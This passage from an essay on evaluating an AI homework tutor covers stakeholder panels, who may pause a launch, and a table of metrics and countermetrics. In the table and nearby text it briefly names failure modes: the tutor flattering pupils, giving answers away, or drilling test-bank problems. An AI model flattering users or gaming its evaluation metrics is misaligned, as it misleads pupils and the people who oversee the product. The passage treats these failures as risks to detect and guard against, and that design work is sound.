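Involving the people affected takes time and money. The 18 sessions in the follow-up study took under 30 hours in total and $360 in vouchers, although recruiting people and analysing what they said must have taken much longer. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year can't do this for each one, but it can choose its metrics with outsiders once, use them in hundreds of tests, and revisit them when the product or its users change. Wallach and colleagues say that teams with little time can follow their framework without outside experts, but recommend involving experts when the stakes are high, mainly to help define the concept and check validity.

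Small groups are rarely representative. Of the 30 people in *I think this is fair*, 29 had a university degree and 19 were in their twenties. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) investigates how people's demographic attributes influence the metrics they prefer for a job-matching system. If this influence is strong, a panel of similar people will choose metrics that reflect only their own preferences. How much this matters depends on the panel's task. To find problems, the homework team should seek out pupils who gave up on the tutor, have dyslexia or share a phone with a sibling, even if that makes the group unrepresentative. The team does need a representative sample to find out how much loss most families would accept.

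Consultation can also be a formality, where a company runs a workshop and then launches what it had already planned. *Reality Check* contrasts consultation with co-creation, in which people work with the designers from the first description of the setting to monitoring after release. A simpler test of whether participants have influence is whether anything they say could still change the metric. The homework team could publish what its panel asked for, what it adopted and why it rejected the rest. It should also involve people early, since Wallach and colleagues note that those left out of defining a concept may feel excluded even if the team later asks them to check it.

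Teams also face pressure to turn everything into a number, because numbers are easier to compare and defend in a launch meeting. Sometimes this helps, as a blind count of unearned praise might have helped OpenAI's testers. But if eight pupils say the tutor makes them feel stupid, a "dignity score" of 3.9 would leave out what it said to them and why it hurt. It is better to show people at the launch meeting the worst few conversations reviewers found, and to ask whether the company would accept a thousand more like them.

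### Who may block a launch

A promise like OpenAI's to block launches on qualitative signals can work only if specific people have the authority to stop a launch. If testers can only advise the manager who wants to launch, the manager will tend to give more weight to a favourable metric than to their evidence, especially near a deadline.

The homework team could let any of three people pause a launch for five working days: the user researcher, the lead maths teacher and the person responsible for pupils' safety. They would have to give at least one concrete example of the problem and say what further evidence would settle the matter. Only a senior manager whose targets don't depend on the launch could end the pause early, and they would have to give written reasons. The five-day limit keeps the delay from a false alarm short, and by recording every pause, the company could eventually learn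 how often its reviewers were right.

It is harder to decide whether outsiders should also be able to stop a launch. Pupils and parents may not see all the evidence, and a company can't easily show them every unreleased feature. But if only employees can stop a launch, the people with the most to lose still depend on the company's goodwill. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee the panel a written answer on ordinary changes and let it pause changes that could cause serious harm, such as a new way of responding to pupils in distress.

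### The homework tutor's metrics

Suppose the team follows this advice. Its panel of pupils, parents and teachers agrees that the main aim is for pupils to manage without the tutor, but the pupils also insist that the tutor should help them finish their homework. The team chooses four success metrics.

| Success metric | Likely failure | Countermetric | Margin | Qualitative check | Responsible person |
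|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils who solve an unseen problem alone a week later | The tutor drills the types of problem in the test bank | Share who solve a problem that combines two topics | Fall of 1 percentage point | Twelve pupils explain their working aloud | Lead maths teacher |
| Homework problems solved correctly per week | The tutor gives answers away | Share who solve the unseen problem alone | Fall of 1 point | Teachers read 50 conversations | Curriculum specialist |
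| Share of pupils who return the next week | Pupils can't start without the tutor | Share who try a first step before asking for help | Fall of 2 points | Twenty pupils keep a diary for two weeks | User researcher |
| Share of pupils who say they understand the topic | The tutor flatters them | Share who say they understand but get the unseen problem wrong | Rise of 1 point | Interviews with ten of these pupils | Assessment specialist |

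The team counts pupils who skip the unseen problem as not having solved it, so the tutor can't improve the figure by discouraging weaker pupils from trying. It also keeps the unseen problems out of the tutor's training. The responsible person checks both the number and the qualitative evidence and, if they conflict, asks someone with the power to delay a launch to do so.

To help the panel discuss margins, the team expresses them as numbers of pupils. With three million pupils, a fall of one percentage point means that 30,000 more can't solve the problem alone. The panel might reasonably ask for a tighter limit, but that would require a larger test. If 60% of pupils can currently solve the problem, and the team allows for four guardrails as Spotify does, it needs about 55,000 pupils in each group for the 1-point margin. Halving the margin would require four times as many. The original test,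 with 10,000 in each group, would have been too small for either margin.

The team sets a separate limit for pupils' safety, and no gain in learning can make up for breaching it. Before each launch, the person responsible for safety tests the new version with prepared conversations in which a pupil mentions self-harm or abuse. If it does worse than the current version, the team stops the launch.

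The team no longer counts messages per pupil, its original success metric, in favour of a launch. The team still tracks it because a sudden rise may mean that pupils are having to repeat their requests.
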